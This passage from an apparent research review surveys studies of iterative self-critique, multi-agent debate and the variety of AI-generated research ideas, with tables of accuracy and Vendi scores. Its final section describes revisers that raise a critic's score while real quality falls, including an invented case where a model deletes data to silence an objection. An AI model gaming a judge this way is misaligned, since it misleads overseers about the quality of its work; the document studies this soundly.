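*Another Turn, Better Output?* (Javaji, Gauri and Zhu, 2025) compared vague and specific revision instructions on code, maths and research ideas, with 50 tasks of each kind. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B each wrote a first answer and then revised it 11 times. The vague instructions were to improve the answer, make it better or refine it. The specific ones named a goal, such as faster code or a more practical idea. The loop had no external check, and after the first answer the model saw only its latest answer and the instruction, not the task.

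Correctness fell most on coding tasks. In the runs that asked for speed, 90% of Claude's first programs passed their tests, but the pass rates of the strongest models often fell to nearly zero by the fourth version. The weaker models declined too. Under vague instructions, Claude's code grew to more than 40 times its original length. The missing task description probably explains part of the steep fall in pass rates, since a model that isn't given the problem can easily drop a requirement that the tests cover.

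Specific instructions usually improved the quality they named. When GPT-OSS-20B was asked for readable code, its readability score from a Gemini judge rose from 8.6 to 9.1 out of 10. But they didn't prevent the loss of correctness, and a narrow goal could make the code worse in other ways. When Claude was asked for fast code, its score for keeping the solution in proportion to the problem fell from 9.3 to 2.4.

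On maths, later rounds appeared to help. Across all instructions, Llama's accuracy rose from 6.9% to 40.5% and Claude's from 32.4% to 45.2%. Asking the models to explain each step in more detail worked best, with Llama reaching about 82% and Claude 76%. Llama ended at about 34% when told to improve the solution, 44% when told to make it better, and no more than 16% when told to refine it. Asking for an alternative method didn't work well either.

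These gains need independent confirmation. The problems were rated above 7 out of 10 for difficulty, so it is surprising that a small model would overtake Claude on them, especially without seeing the questions after the first round. A Gemini model that was given the correct solutions marked the answers, and lenient marking may account for some of the gains.

Research ideas have no right answer, so Gemini 2.5 Pro scored them for originality and feasibility. Asking for novelty raised originality in the early rounds but lowered feasibility over time. When asked for practicality, Claude produced ideas with near-perfect scores for feasibility and clarity by the eighth version. The ideas changed most in the first few rounds and only slightly after the fifth. When asked for novelty, Llama expanded its ideas to more than 16 times their original length, but fewer than 9% of the two- and three-word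 phrases in the last version were new, compared with 84% of Claude's.

A fixed instruction works like a critic that makes the same comment on every draft. A critic that reads the draft can at least stop asking for speed once the program is fast enough. Both experiments therefore show what revision does without a critic's judgement, and a good critic should do better.

### Free answers and multiple choice

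The answer format may also affect how much a loop changes the answer. A model that writes a free-form answer can correct any part of it but can also stray from the question. Choosing among fixed options prevents this, though the model may keep its first choice.

*Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking six models the same questions in both formats. One set of questions was about what the pronouns in a sentence refer to, and the other was about common misconceptions. The models reviewed their earlier answers for five rounds and could still see the question, but had no external check.

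One question was "All Mexicans are members of what Church?", and the right answer is that no such church exists. In the free format, Llama-3.1-8B first answered the Roman Catholic Church and corrected itself in the first review. In the multiple-choice format, it switched from one wrong option to another, kept that one for four rounds and chose the right option only in the fifth.

Rahmani and colleagues report a similar contrast overall. Multiple-choice answers seldom changed, while free answers often changed in both directions, with more false reversals in later rounds. They also describe rapid early gains for free answers, but their accuracy figures show little sign of those gains. The table gives scores in percent, averaged over the six models, under the simplest of the three prompts.

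| Questions and format | First answer | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, free answer | 21.3 | 22.2 | 21.7 |
| Pronouns, multiple choice | 36.5 | 35.3 | 38.2 |
| Misconceptions, free answer | 73.3 | 71.6 | 72.6 |
| Misconceptions, multiple choice | 57.5 | 59.5 | 61.9 |

After five rounds, scores for the free answers were within a point of their starting values, so corrections and false reversals had largely cancelled out. Scores for the multiple-choice answers rose by about two points on one set and four on the other. Judging from the scores, each set had only about 100 questions, so one question changes a model's score by about a point, and most of these changes are too small to mean much.

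Some individual models changed more. On the misconceptions, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B's free answers fell from 81% to 68%, while that of a small reasoning model based on Llama rose from 73% to 79%. Neither format reliably prevented a model from getting worse.

### Debates among equals

In a debate between models, each agent reads the others' answers and, like a reviser, has to decide whether to give up its own, although no agent has the role of critic.

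Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, ran two-round debates between three agents, with no external check. They used different combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and took 100 questions each from CommonSenseQA, GSM8K and MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects), with five repetitions. The table compares a majority vote on the agents' first answers with a majority vote after the debate, in percent correct.

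| Group | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Three Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Across all ten groups, debate lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 comparisons, including every one on CommonSenseQA. Several of these drops were within the margin of error. The gains were mostly on GSM8K, where discussion may have helped because agents can check each other's arithmetic step by step.

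False reversals were more common than corrections, and the agents made them more often in the second round than in the first. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues tried to reduce false reversals by telling the agents they would receive a payoff for each correct answer. The prompt didn't reduce them, and in many cases they became more frequent.

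*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) tested two larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, on CommonSenseQA and 1,000 questions from a harder version of MMLU, again with no external check on the debates. It focused on questions where the agents disagreed at first and at least one was right. With two agents, between 55% and 86% of these debates did not end with both agents right. With three, between 27% and 52% did not end with all of them right. In some of these debates the agents never agreed, so the figures overstate how often an agent abandoned a right answer.

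In another setup, a judge read the debate and chose the final answer. When the debaters disagreed and one of them was right, the judge chose a wrong answer in 31% to 59% of cases, depending on the models and the test.

Debate did raise accuracy in some of these groups. On the harder exam questions, a single Qwen model scored 66.5%, three Qwen agents in a debate scored 72.1%, and a mixed group of three with a judge scored 74.2%. On CommonSenseQA, no group gained much more than one percentage point. The baseline in these comparisons is a single answer, so they don't show whether debate did better than a majority vote using the same amount of compute.

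Yao and colleagues also used prompts to set how agreeable each agent was, on an eight-point scale from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". Without a judge, groups of only peacemakers did worst. Groups that mixed peacemakers with troublemakers did best, since one agent has to defend a right answer and another has to be willing to adopt it. The judge's agreeableness made little difference.

Models give up right answers after reading a plausible argument for a wrong one, even when the argument comes from a weaker model. This problem carries over from debate to a critic and a reviser, but most of debate's safeguards don't. Debaters answer independently before they talk, so their agreement is some evidence that an answer is right, and a vote can preserve an answer that one of them abandons. A critique and revision loop usually has a single draft. The critic reads it before commenting, so its judgment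 isn't independent, and if the reviser makes a right answer wrong, no other agent still has the original.

Debaters and revisers also face pressure from different sources. A debater can be swayed by being outnumbered, whereas a reviser hears from one critic whose job is to find faults, and the reviser is often told to act on them. This could make a reviser more compliant than a debater, but we can't tell from debate experiments whether it does.

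### Strong and weak first answers

The accuracy recursion predicts that the same loop will lower accuracy that starts high and raise accuracy that starts low. Comparing strong models with weak ones doesn't test this, because each model has its own rates of breaking and fixing answers. In Wynn and colleagues' debates, the accuracy of GPT groups barely changed, while groups of Mistral agents, the weakest, lost the most accuracy on two of the three tests. In Javaji and colleagues' coding tasks, both strong and weak models declined.

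Wang-Lin and colleagues came closer to a proper test by running the same loop on correct and incorrect programs. We can use their rates to estimate when a round does net harm. Suppose Gemini reviews 100 programs, 38 of them correct, and rewrites each file in full. At a damage rate of 16.5% it breaks about six of the correct programs, and at a repair rate of 10.1% it fixes about six of the others. If more than 38 were correct at the start, the round would break more programs than it fixed. When Gemini fixes one bug per round, the break-even point is only about 7% correct. These estimates are rough because the rates are averages over whole runs, not single rounds.

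The same data also show a limit of the recursion, which assumes that a program the loop has broken is as easy to repair as one that was wrong from the start. When Gemini fixed one bug per round, it repaired 6.2% of the programs it had broken itself, compared with 2.3% in runs that began with an incorrect program. For Qwen, the rates were 4.1% and 0.4%. Reversing a recent edit is presumably easier than finding the original author's mistake. If so, strong first drafts can keep some of their advantage over weak ones. Gemini's whole-file rewrites showed the reverse pattern, with rates of 4.0% and 10.1%.

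Some loops improve weak first drafts, but mostly on tasks that the model could nearly solve already. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (ICML 2026) followed failing programs by GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 through ten repair attempts. The tasks came from four programming benchmarks in Python and Java. Tests scored every attempt, but it is unclear whether the critic saw the results.

A failing program was 36 times more likely to recover if another first draft for the same task had already passed, so writing another draft might have worked just as well for many of the programs that recovered. The first attempt produced 53% of the total gain in the share of tests passed. About 38% of the programs that never recovered came back unchanged ten times in a row.

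Giving the model the full history of its attempts raised that figure to about 49%. The history didn't improve the recovery rate overall, and on a set of competition problems it lowered the rate by 7.5 percentage points. Seeing its earlier attempts may have encouraged the model to repeat itself. These results cover only programs that started out wrong, so they don't show how many working programs the loop would have broken.

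Results also depend on the kind of model and the kind of error. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) tested four models on three sets of coding tasks. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 kept improving over repeated rounds, while the others levelled off early. The models often fixed syntax errors and crashes quickly, but logic errors tended to persist. It is unclear whether this loop had an external check.

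Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, ran each program and gave the model any resulting error messages. Seven models had up to five attempts at each of 421 short programming tasks, and all of them improved. An error message gives the model a real fault to look for. Running the program can also protect strong first drafts, because the loop has no reason to change a program that runs without errors.

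## Loss of originality and variety in open-ended work

A loop can test a program by running it, but it can't test a research proposal that way, so researchers who study open-ended work compare ideas with other ideas. Their findings depend on which ideas they compare. The claim that a loop drifts "toward the mean" can refer to at least three different changes, and evidence for one may not support the others.

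### Three meanings of drift toward the mean

- A single idea may grow more typical of its field. To detect this, we compare each version of a proposal with existing work. The harbour proposal drifted in this sense when the reviser replaced the snapping shrimp with a standard index of underwater sound.
- A set of ideas may grow more alike. Here we compare the ideas with one another, so we are measuring *diversity* instead of originality.
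- Ideas may stay close to their sources. Here we compare each idea with the papers that the generator read before writing it.

Originality and variety are separate properties. If a hundred harbour authorities used the same loop and all received a proposal about snapping shrimp, each proposal would be unusual compared with published research, but the set would have almost no variety. A hundred routine proposals on a hundred subjects would be varied but not original. An idea can also differ greatly from its sources and still resemble existing work in another well-studied area.

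Many studies examine only a system's finished ideas, often by comparing them with human work. These studies can show that the ideas are too similar, but not that critique and revision caused the similarity.

### Measuring the variety of a set

To compare ideas automatically, researchers usually turn each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common.

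The Vendi score turns these similarities into an effective number of different ideas. Friedman and Dieng took the approach from ecology, as they explain in *The Vendi Score* (2022), where researchers use a similar formula to measure the diversity of species. Let K be a table of the similarities between n ideas, with 1s on the diagonal. The eigenvalues of K/n, written λ₁ to λₙ, are never negative and add up to 1. Roughly, each gives the share of the set that lies along one independent theme. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

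Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

If four ideas are identical, every entry in K is 1. One eigenvalue of K/4 is then 1 and the others are 0, so the entropy is 0 and the score is 1. If the four ideas are completely different, every entry off the diagonal is 0. All four eigenvalues are then 1/4, so the entropy is log 4 and the score is 4. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) notes that these are the lowest and highest possible scores for a set of four. The table adds two cases in between.

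| Four ideas | Eigenvalues of K/4 | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Every pair has a similarity of 0.8 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.8 |
| Two different ideas, each appearing twice | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 2 |
| All wholly different | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 |

Proposals on the same topic share much of their vocabulary, so their scores tend to be low. Fifty proposals in which every pair had a similarity of 0.8 would score only about 3.5. The size of the set also affects the score, since 25 proposals with the same similarity would score about 3.0.

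A simpler measure is the distance from the group's centre. We average the embeddings to find the centre, calculate each idea's similarity to it, and subtract the average similarity from 1. Four identical ideas score 0, and four wholly different ideas score 0.5 because each is part of the average and so has a similarity of 0.5 to it.

Both measures describe variety within a set. A tight cluster could have a highly original idea at its centre, so a low score doesn't mean that the ideas are typical of their field. To test whether they are, researchers would have to measure the ideas' distance from the centre of the field's existing papers. They could test whether the ideas stay close to their sources by measuring distance from the centre of the source papers instead.

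### Variety in discussion groups

*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 machine learning topics. In the main experiments, three agents based on DeepSeek-V3 discussed a topic for several rounds, and the discussion was then condensed into one proposal. Each kind of group held 50 separate discussions per topic.

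The groups differed in the roles their prompts gave to members. The table shows the Vendi score for each kind of group and the ratings out of 10 that DeepSeek-V3 gave to a sample of 60 proposals.

| Group | Vendi score | Overall quality | Novelty | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior researchers only | 8.08 | 7.88 | 6.48 | 7.95 |
| Senior leader with junior researchers | 6.93 | 8.03 | 7.08 | 6.43 |
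| Mixed seniority | 6.08 | 8.32 | 7.92 | 6.43 |
| No distinct roles | 5.57 | 7.95 | 6.75 | 7.03 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 | 8.50 | 8.02 | 6.42 |

The junior groups produced the most varied proposals and the interdisciplinary experts the least varied, though the experts scored slightly higher on quality. Chen and colleagues suggest that the experts converged on safe generalities. But the judge rated the experts' proposals the most novel and the least workable, whereas a drift toward caution would make proposals less novel and more workable.

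These ratings may be wrong, because the same model wrote and judged the proposals, and the early critic in *AGENTIDEABENCH* gave high marks for originality to fluent recombinations of known ideas. The evidence on variety is better, because five PhD students compared pairs of proposal sets and their majority judgement agreed with the Vendi score in 87% of cases.

The gap between 8.08 and 4.65 overstates how much the groups differed on any one topic. Those scores pool all 20 topics, so they also reflect how much a group's output varied from topic to topic. Within a single topic, the junior groups averaged 2.76 and the interdisciplinary experts 2.20, a difference of about 20%, compared with 42% for the pooled scores.

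Pooling also affects the ranking. Groups with a senior leader had the second-highest pooled score, but within topics they averaged only 2.29, close to the interdisciplinary experts. Groups without distinct roles score 3.09 in most of the tables that report scores within topics, which would make them more varied than the junior groups, but another table implies a score of about 1.66, the lowest of all.

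### Authority and deference

Chen and colleagues conclude that expertise narrows the range of ideas only when it comes with a hierarchy. In a further experiment, they had all the agents talk as equals and changed only how the prompts described them. Agents described as senior researchers then scored 3.02 for variety within topics and those described as junior researchers 2.89, a small but statistically significant reversal. Directive instructions did not produce significantly less variety than open-ended ones.

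The transcripts suggest how a hierarchy might do this. In one discussion of neuroscience, the leader assigned one collaborator the uses of brain imaging and the other its limits and ethics. Both kept to these assignments, and the final title recombined the leader's themes. In a junior group discussing causal reasoning, by contrast, one student raised a new problem by asking how researchers can check their assumptions when they don't know the true causal structure.

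Chen and colleagues also looked for such behaviour across many sessions. In about 61% of the sessions with a leader, collaborators opened with phrases such as "Building on", while phrases of disagreement appeared in under 1%. The collaborators' contributions had an average similarity of 0.63 to the leader's opening statement, compared with 0.44 to the first speaker's opening statement in the junior groups.

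Some of this deference came from the prompts, which set the junior agents up to follow the leader. Critique and revision loops are similar, since their prompts usually tell the reviser to act on the critic's comments. But the agents in this experiment worked in discussion groups. No agent had the job of finding faults in a finished draft, and the group wrote its proposal only at the end. The experiment therefore shows that deference can reduce variety, but it did not test whether a critic's comments do.

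It is also unclear whether talking less would preserve more variety. Chen and colleagues recommend having agents write independently before they talk, but in their controlled comparison, senior agents who did this scored 2.67 for variety within topics, while those who saw the whole conversation from the start scored 3.13. Junior agents scored almost the same either way. With GPT-5.1, independent writing scored 2.53 and the standard discussion format scored 1.66, but a version in which every agent saw the full history scored 2.82.

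### Variety within and between sessions

Ideas can spread out within a discussion even when separate discussions end in similar places. Chen and colleagues found that as a discussion went on, the group's general direction changed less from round to round, but its ideas spread further around that direction. For example, a group might begin with synaptic plasticity and branch into molecular models, clinical uses and network simulations. If 50 groups did the same, each discussion would look increasingly varied, but the 50 final proposals would have much in common.

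The neuroscience proposals fit this description. Several of the interdisciplinary experts' titles were small variations on the same combination of multi-scale modelling, synaptic plasticity and clinical use. The junior groups' titles covered attention, memory replay and alternatives to a standard training method, among other subjects. Across all topics, the experts used 729 different words in 924 titles, while the junior groups used 958 in only 632.

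A user who runs one session might therefore be satisfied, while a funding agency that receives proposals from hundreds of users would see much repetition. The main comparison shows that separate sessions produced similar proposals, but it can't show whether discussion made them more similar, because all five kinds of group held a discussion.

Some systems also lose variety when they combine several proposals into one. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) describes three models that independently tried to solve a mathematical problem. One proposed a structured pattern and another proposed a list of identical values. The agent that combined the proposals chose the list, which did score better, but the agent's mathematical argument for choosing it was wrong. Because the agent dropped the structured pattern, the system lost the chance to develop it into a better solution.

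*TUMIX* (2025) found a similar loss over several rounds in which agents shared their answers to hard exam questions and then revised them. On all three question sets, the chance that at least one agent had the right answer fell steadily. The agents' average accuracy rose at first, then levelled off on two sets and declined on the third. The agents gradually settled on one shared answer, which was sometimes wrong. Sharing answers can therefore improve average accuracy, at least for a few rounds, while reducing the variety of answers.

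### Near-duplicates in critique loops

The most direct evidence suggests that critique and revision loops increase variety. In *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation*, Ueda, Hirota and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini propose ideas on seven topics in AI and language processing. In the main versions, the same model then criticised and revised its ideas for zero to four rounds. Each version produced 100 ideas per topic.

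Ueda and colleagues then removed near-duplicates, which they defined as ideas with a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also had GPT-4 compare the expanded proposals in a tournament against those from the one-round loop. The last two columns show the share of top-ranked proposals that came from the longer loop. A share of 0.50 means the two loops did equally well.

| Rounds | Share of ideas that were not duplicates | Share of top 10 | Share of top 40 |
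|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | not compared | not compared |
| 1 | 0.77 | baseline | baseline |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

Critique and revision reduced the number of near-copies, although the gain was small by the fourth round. Repeating the loop helped more than adding critics. The share of distinct ideas was 0.85 after three successive rounds, compared with 0.80 when three critics commented at the same time and the model revised once.

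Judged quality hardly changed with more rounds. Across seven topics, a share of 0.52 in the top 10 is only one or two proposals more than an even split. The tournament also left out ideas that had received no critique, so it can't show whether the first round improved quality. Nobody checked GPT-4's choices against human judgements.

A more important limitation of the duplicate count is that it ignores all similarity below the threshold. Suppose that among four ideas, one pair has a similarity of 0.85 and every other pair has a similarity of 0.2. The filter removes one idea, so 75% survive. If revision then makes the ideas more alike, so that every pair has a similarity of 0.75, all four survive and the share of distinct ideas rises to 100%. But the Vendi score falls from 3.1 to 2.0, because the set as a whole has become much less varied.

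Revision might also bring the similarity of two near-copies below 0.8 without changing their central idea. For example, one might gain a medical dataset and the other a legal one while both still test the same method. The count is also based only on comparisons among the ideas, so they could all have become more typical of the field.

Despite these limitations, the result is evidence against the simple drift model. If each round pulled every idea strongly toward one safe point, as in that model, more ideas should eventually have crossed the threshold and become duplicates, but Ueda and colleagues found fewer duplicates after every additional round. A weaker pull could still have been present, and they could test for it by calculating the Vendi score of the ideas they already have.

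How a system chooses which ideas to refine also affects the variety of its ideas. In *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026), refining every idea led to more duplicates than refining only some. The paper attributes this partly to refining several versions of nearly the same idea, which selecting for variety could avoid. The system still needed some refinement, because generating and ranking alone produced no strong, distinct ideas.

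The form of the feedback may also matter. *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) tested this with people who developed their own ideas in conversation with a language model. When the model asked questions, their ideas became more varied than at the start. When it made suggestions, variety was limited in a standard creativity task but stayed high when people invented products. Similar suggestions can lead many people to the same answer, while a question leaves each person to find their own. It is unclear how much of this benefit would remain if a language model answered the questions, since it might give similar answers each time.

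### Research agents and human papers

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, compared 219,655 AI-generated ideas with human papers in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer to offshore wind power. They tested four research agents and a single model call, each with five language models. For each idea, the system received the titles and abstracts of five related papers.

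They measured variety as the average cosine distance between ideas in the same research area. They also measured how far each idea was from the centre of its five source papers.

| Source of the ideas | Method | Distance between ideas | Distance from source papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | Writes an idea in one step | 0.546 | 0.265 |
| AI Scientist | Reflects on and revises an idea over five rounds | 0.548 | 0.320 |
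| ResearchAgent | Develops a problem, method and experiment in stages | 0.570 | 0.313 |
| Agent Laboratory | Has two agents discuss a plan | 0.541 | 0.382 |
| Co-Scientist | Ranks and improves competing ideas | 0.563 | 0.328 |
| Human papers | | 0.599 | 0.410 |

Every system produced less varied ideas than the human papers did and stayed closer to its sources. The single call and the AI Scientist, which uses self-refinement, produced almost equally varied ideas, so five rounds of reflection did not meaningfully change the range.

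The AI Scientist's ideas were further from their sources than those from the single call, which is evidence against the idea that a loop pulls work back toward what the model has read. But the AI Scientist could search for more papers, and the single call could not. Tang and Yang think the search helped, but their experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of reflection. The reflection prompt also told the model to "stick to the spirit of the original idea" unless it had glaring problems, which might have limited movement both toward and away from the sources.

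The distance measure doesn't show which part of an idea changed. An LLM compared the ideas with their source papers and judged that 90.4% introduced a new method, but only 10.5% had a new research question. For example, given five papers on learning from large networks, the single call combined random walks through the network with a form of attention based on polynomials. ResearchAgent combined the same two elements and added a matrix of relations between labels. The titles of the source papers already mentioned random walks and label relations. The two proposals use different methods for the same original problem, learning from distant parts of a network.

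Some of the gap with human work may come from how the comparison was set up. An idea based on five papers will often combine them, which places it nearer their centre than any one of the papers is. The human papers in the distance comparison only had to cite one of the five sources, and some may have cited it in passing while working on a different problem. These differences could make the AI ideas look more confined than they are. But they can't explain why the single call and the AI Scientist produced equally varied ideas, since both began with the same papers.

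Ideas from a newer model, GPT-5.4, were also less varied than human papers. On a smaller sample of papers, the model's ideas had an average distance of 0.518, compared with 0.585 for human papers. The shortfall in variety appeared in 11 of the 12 broad fields, all except mathematics, so it isn't specific to AI research.

### Sameness before any critique

Critique can't be the only cause of similar final drafts if a model's first drafts are already alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how similar a model's answers are without critique or revision. They asked each of 25 models to answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each, with settings that allowed some randomness. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

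Different models also gave similar answers, with an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Two versions of Qwen produced exactly the same sentence when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. Using one model as the generator and another as the critic may therefore add less variety than a designer expects.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good answers to the same request should be. Any two descriptions of a phone case, for example, will share some words. Jiang, Chai and colleagues found that answers to unrelated requests had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2, but they acknowledge that this is not a fair baseline.

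Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured the similarity of pairs of answers that responded to the same request but expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still exceeded 0.8, so much of the apparent sameness comes from answering the same request in a similar style. But pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, which leaves some of the sameness unexplained. Neither study collected human answers to the same requests, so we can't tell whether people's answers are more varied.

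The best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind* shows both the lack of variety in models' answers and the difficulty of measuring it. Jiang, Chai and colleagues reported that metaphors about time formed two main groups, comparing time to a river or a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for such metaphors and had another model label the answers. The river appeared in 80.5% of answers, and the many other comparisons were rare. Among answers that gave only one metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86, calculated with an entropy formula like the one behind the Vendi score. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 subjects they tested.

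The rare answers matter for loop design because they show that a model can produce alternatives without further training. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. A generator that takes its first answer will usually produce the common one, the river, and a critic that sees only that answer has no alternatives to compare it with.

Mixing models can also increase variety, despite the similarities between them. Chen and colleagues ran junior groups on 20 topics, with one agent using DeepSeek-V3, one using GPT-4o and one using Claude Sonnet 4. The Vendi score within topics, a measure of diversity, averaged 3.40, compared with 2.76 when all three agents used DeepSeek-V3.

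In a smaller test on five topics, mixing models raised the Vendi score of the interdisciplinary groups from 2.20 to 2.94 but did not help the junior groups. The test used 25 proposals per topic instead of 50, which lowers the score and so probably understated the benefit. The groups' structure and the models they share both seem to affect variety, but the experiments don't reliably show how much each contributes.

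### Which form of drift the evidence supports

There is fairly strong evidence that agents' ideas have limited variety and stay close to their sources, but the same is true of ideas that have gone through no critique. Neither Tang and Yang's comparison nor Ueda and colleagues' experiment shows that critique and revision make either problem worse. It is more accurate to say that a loop starts with a narrow range of ideas and often fails to widen it.

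There is less evidence on whether a single idea becomes more typical, as the argument about conservative critics predicts. *AGENTIDEABENCH* found that a loop raised originality for two models and lowered it for two others. In *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*, an LLM judge found that the system conceded 61% of the critics' 332 demands. The critiques clearly changed the hypotheses, mostly in the first round, but the paper's measure of change doesn't show whether the new versions were closer to existing work.

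Researchers have rarely studied this question. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) tests whether repeated revision settles into a stable text, and notes that most earlier work examined only whether revision improved the output. A text can become stable and still be original, so a study of typicality would have to compare each version with the literature.

Ordinary first drafts may not be a good test of this kind of drift. If a model's drafts are already close to the safe work that the critic favours, they have little originality to lose, and even a strongly conservative critic will appear harmless. A better test would start with unusual ideas that experts consider sound and some routine ones for comparison. If the unusual ideas became more typical over several rounds while the routine ones stayed the same, the loop would be removing originality. If the routine ideas meanwhile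 became more unusual, the pattern would instead resemble the chains of learners, which return to their prior from any starting point.

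## When scores rise and quality does not

A developer who runs a critique and revision loop usually can't ask experts to rate each draft or compare it with the literature, and instead sees the critic's score, which can rise while the work gets worse. The critic names a fault, the reviser removes it, and the critic finds less to object to. In the harbour example, the reviser deleted the weeks after dredging, so the critic's complaint about contaminated recordings no longer applied. A score based on the critic's complaints would have gone up, and nothing in the new draft showed what was lost by deleting those weeks.

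### Two scores for the same drafts

The table gives invented scores out of 10, averaged over 100 proposals that go through five rounds. The experts see the proposals but not the critiques.

| Version | Critic's score | Experts' score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 5.8 | 6.0 | −0.2 |
| Round 1 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 0.2 |
| Round 2 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 0.8 |
| Round 3 | 8.0 | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| Round 4 | 8.4 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
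| Round 5 | 8.6 | 5.5 | 3.1 |

The critic's score rises in every round and is close to leveling off, but the experts' score peaks after round 2 and is below the first draft's by round 4. A developer who stops when the critic's score reaches 8 gets the version from round 3, which the experts scored lower than the two earlier revisions, and one who waits for the critic's score to level off gets the version the experts scored lowest.

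*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes the same curve for systems that optimise a learned measure of quality. With enough optimisation, true quality peaks and then falls. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), this tends to happen when the score is easier to satisfy than the real goal. Deleting the weeks after dredging takes less work than filtering out the noise, and it answers the critic's objection just as well.

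The two scores can diverge for at least three reasons. The critic may favour its own model's style, the reviser may adapt to whatever this critic rewards, or the text may become more polished while its errors remain.

### Critics that favour their own model's text

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured how far models overrate their own work. They defined *self-bias* as the average difference between a model's score for its own output and the true score:

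bias = (1/n) · Σ (model's score for output i − true score of output i)

The study tested six models on translation, sentence writing and maths, with up to ten rounds of self-refinement. In the translation task, each minor error lowered the score by one point and each major error by five, to a minimum of −25. Each model kept a revision only if its own score for the text went up. For translations from Yoruba to English, a graduate student also marked 50 examples per model, before revision and after ten rounds.

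| Model | Own score, first draft | Own score, round 10 | Human score, first draft | Human score, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −6.92 | −0.52 | −15.0 | −15.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.61 | −0.03 | −22.2 | −21.9 |
| Gemini | −8.92 | −0.72 | −17.3 | −18.3 |

By round 10 the models rated their translations as almost flawless, while the human scores had barely changed. Some of the rise in the models' scores came from the rule for keeping revisions, which never let a score fall and favoured versions that the model happened to overrate. Selection can inflate scores even without revision. When Llama-2-7B chose the translation it rated highest from 32 independent attempts, its bias was 20.9, compared with 8.75 for a single attempt. But the rule doesn't explain why the human scores failed to improve, which is the more important result, although it depends on one annotator.

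A model could also overrate its work because it is weak in Yoruba and misses errors in anyone's translation. To test whether models favor their own style, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrase 100 translations from another system. GPT-4 and Gemini had scored the original translations more harshly than an automatic measure based on reference translations. The paraphrases scored lower on the automatic measure, but the models rated them as improvements.

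Self-bias didn't always prevent progress. In the sentence-writing task, the share of GPT-3.5's texts that included every required word rose from about 2% to about 20% by the fifth round, though the model's own estimate rose faster. Self-bias levelled off after five rounds in the largest of three Llama-2 models but kept growing in the two smaller ones.

Evidence from newer models is mixed. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reconsidered verdicts labelled as either its own or another model's. The label changed its accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points. This is evidence that the model does not favour verdicts just because they are labelled as its own, but a critic could still prefer its own style in unlabelled drafts. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), a simulation of repeated peer review, AI reviewers had accepted every LLM-written paper by the third round but still had not accepted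 5% of the human-written papers after the sixth. The reviewers may have preferred machine-written prose, or those human-written papers may have been weaker.

A shared preference can also do damage without any critique. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite converted pictures of tables into web code, criticised the result and revised it seven times. In one case the critic objected to a section label in an ordinary cell, and the reviser turned it into a heading across the full width of the table. Such headings are common in web design, but the original label had matched the reference answer.

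On 476 financial tables, average accuracy fell from 0.792 to 0.772 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it hardly changed on 272 tables from other documents. When Kim removed the critiques and told the model only to improve its output, the loss was the same size on the 99 tables that allowed a comparison. The model's habits in rewriting therefore seem to have caused the loss, even without critiques. The average loss is uncertain, though, because a similar loss in a follow-up experiment disappeared when Kim later reran that experiment.

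### Revisers that adapt to the critic

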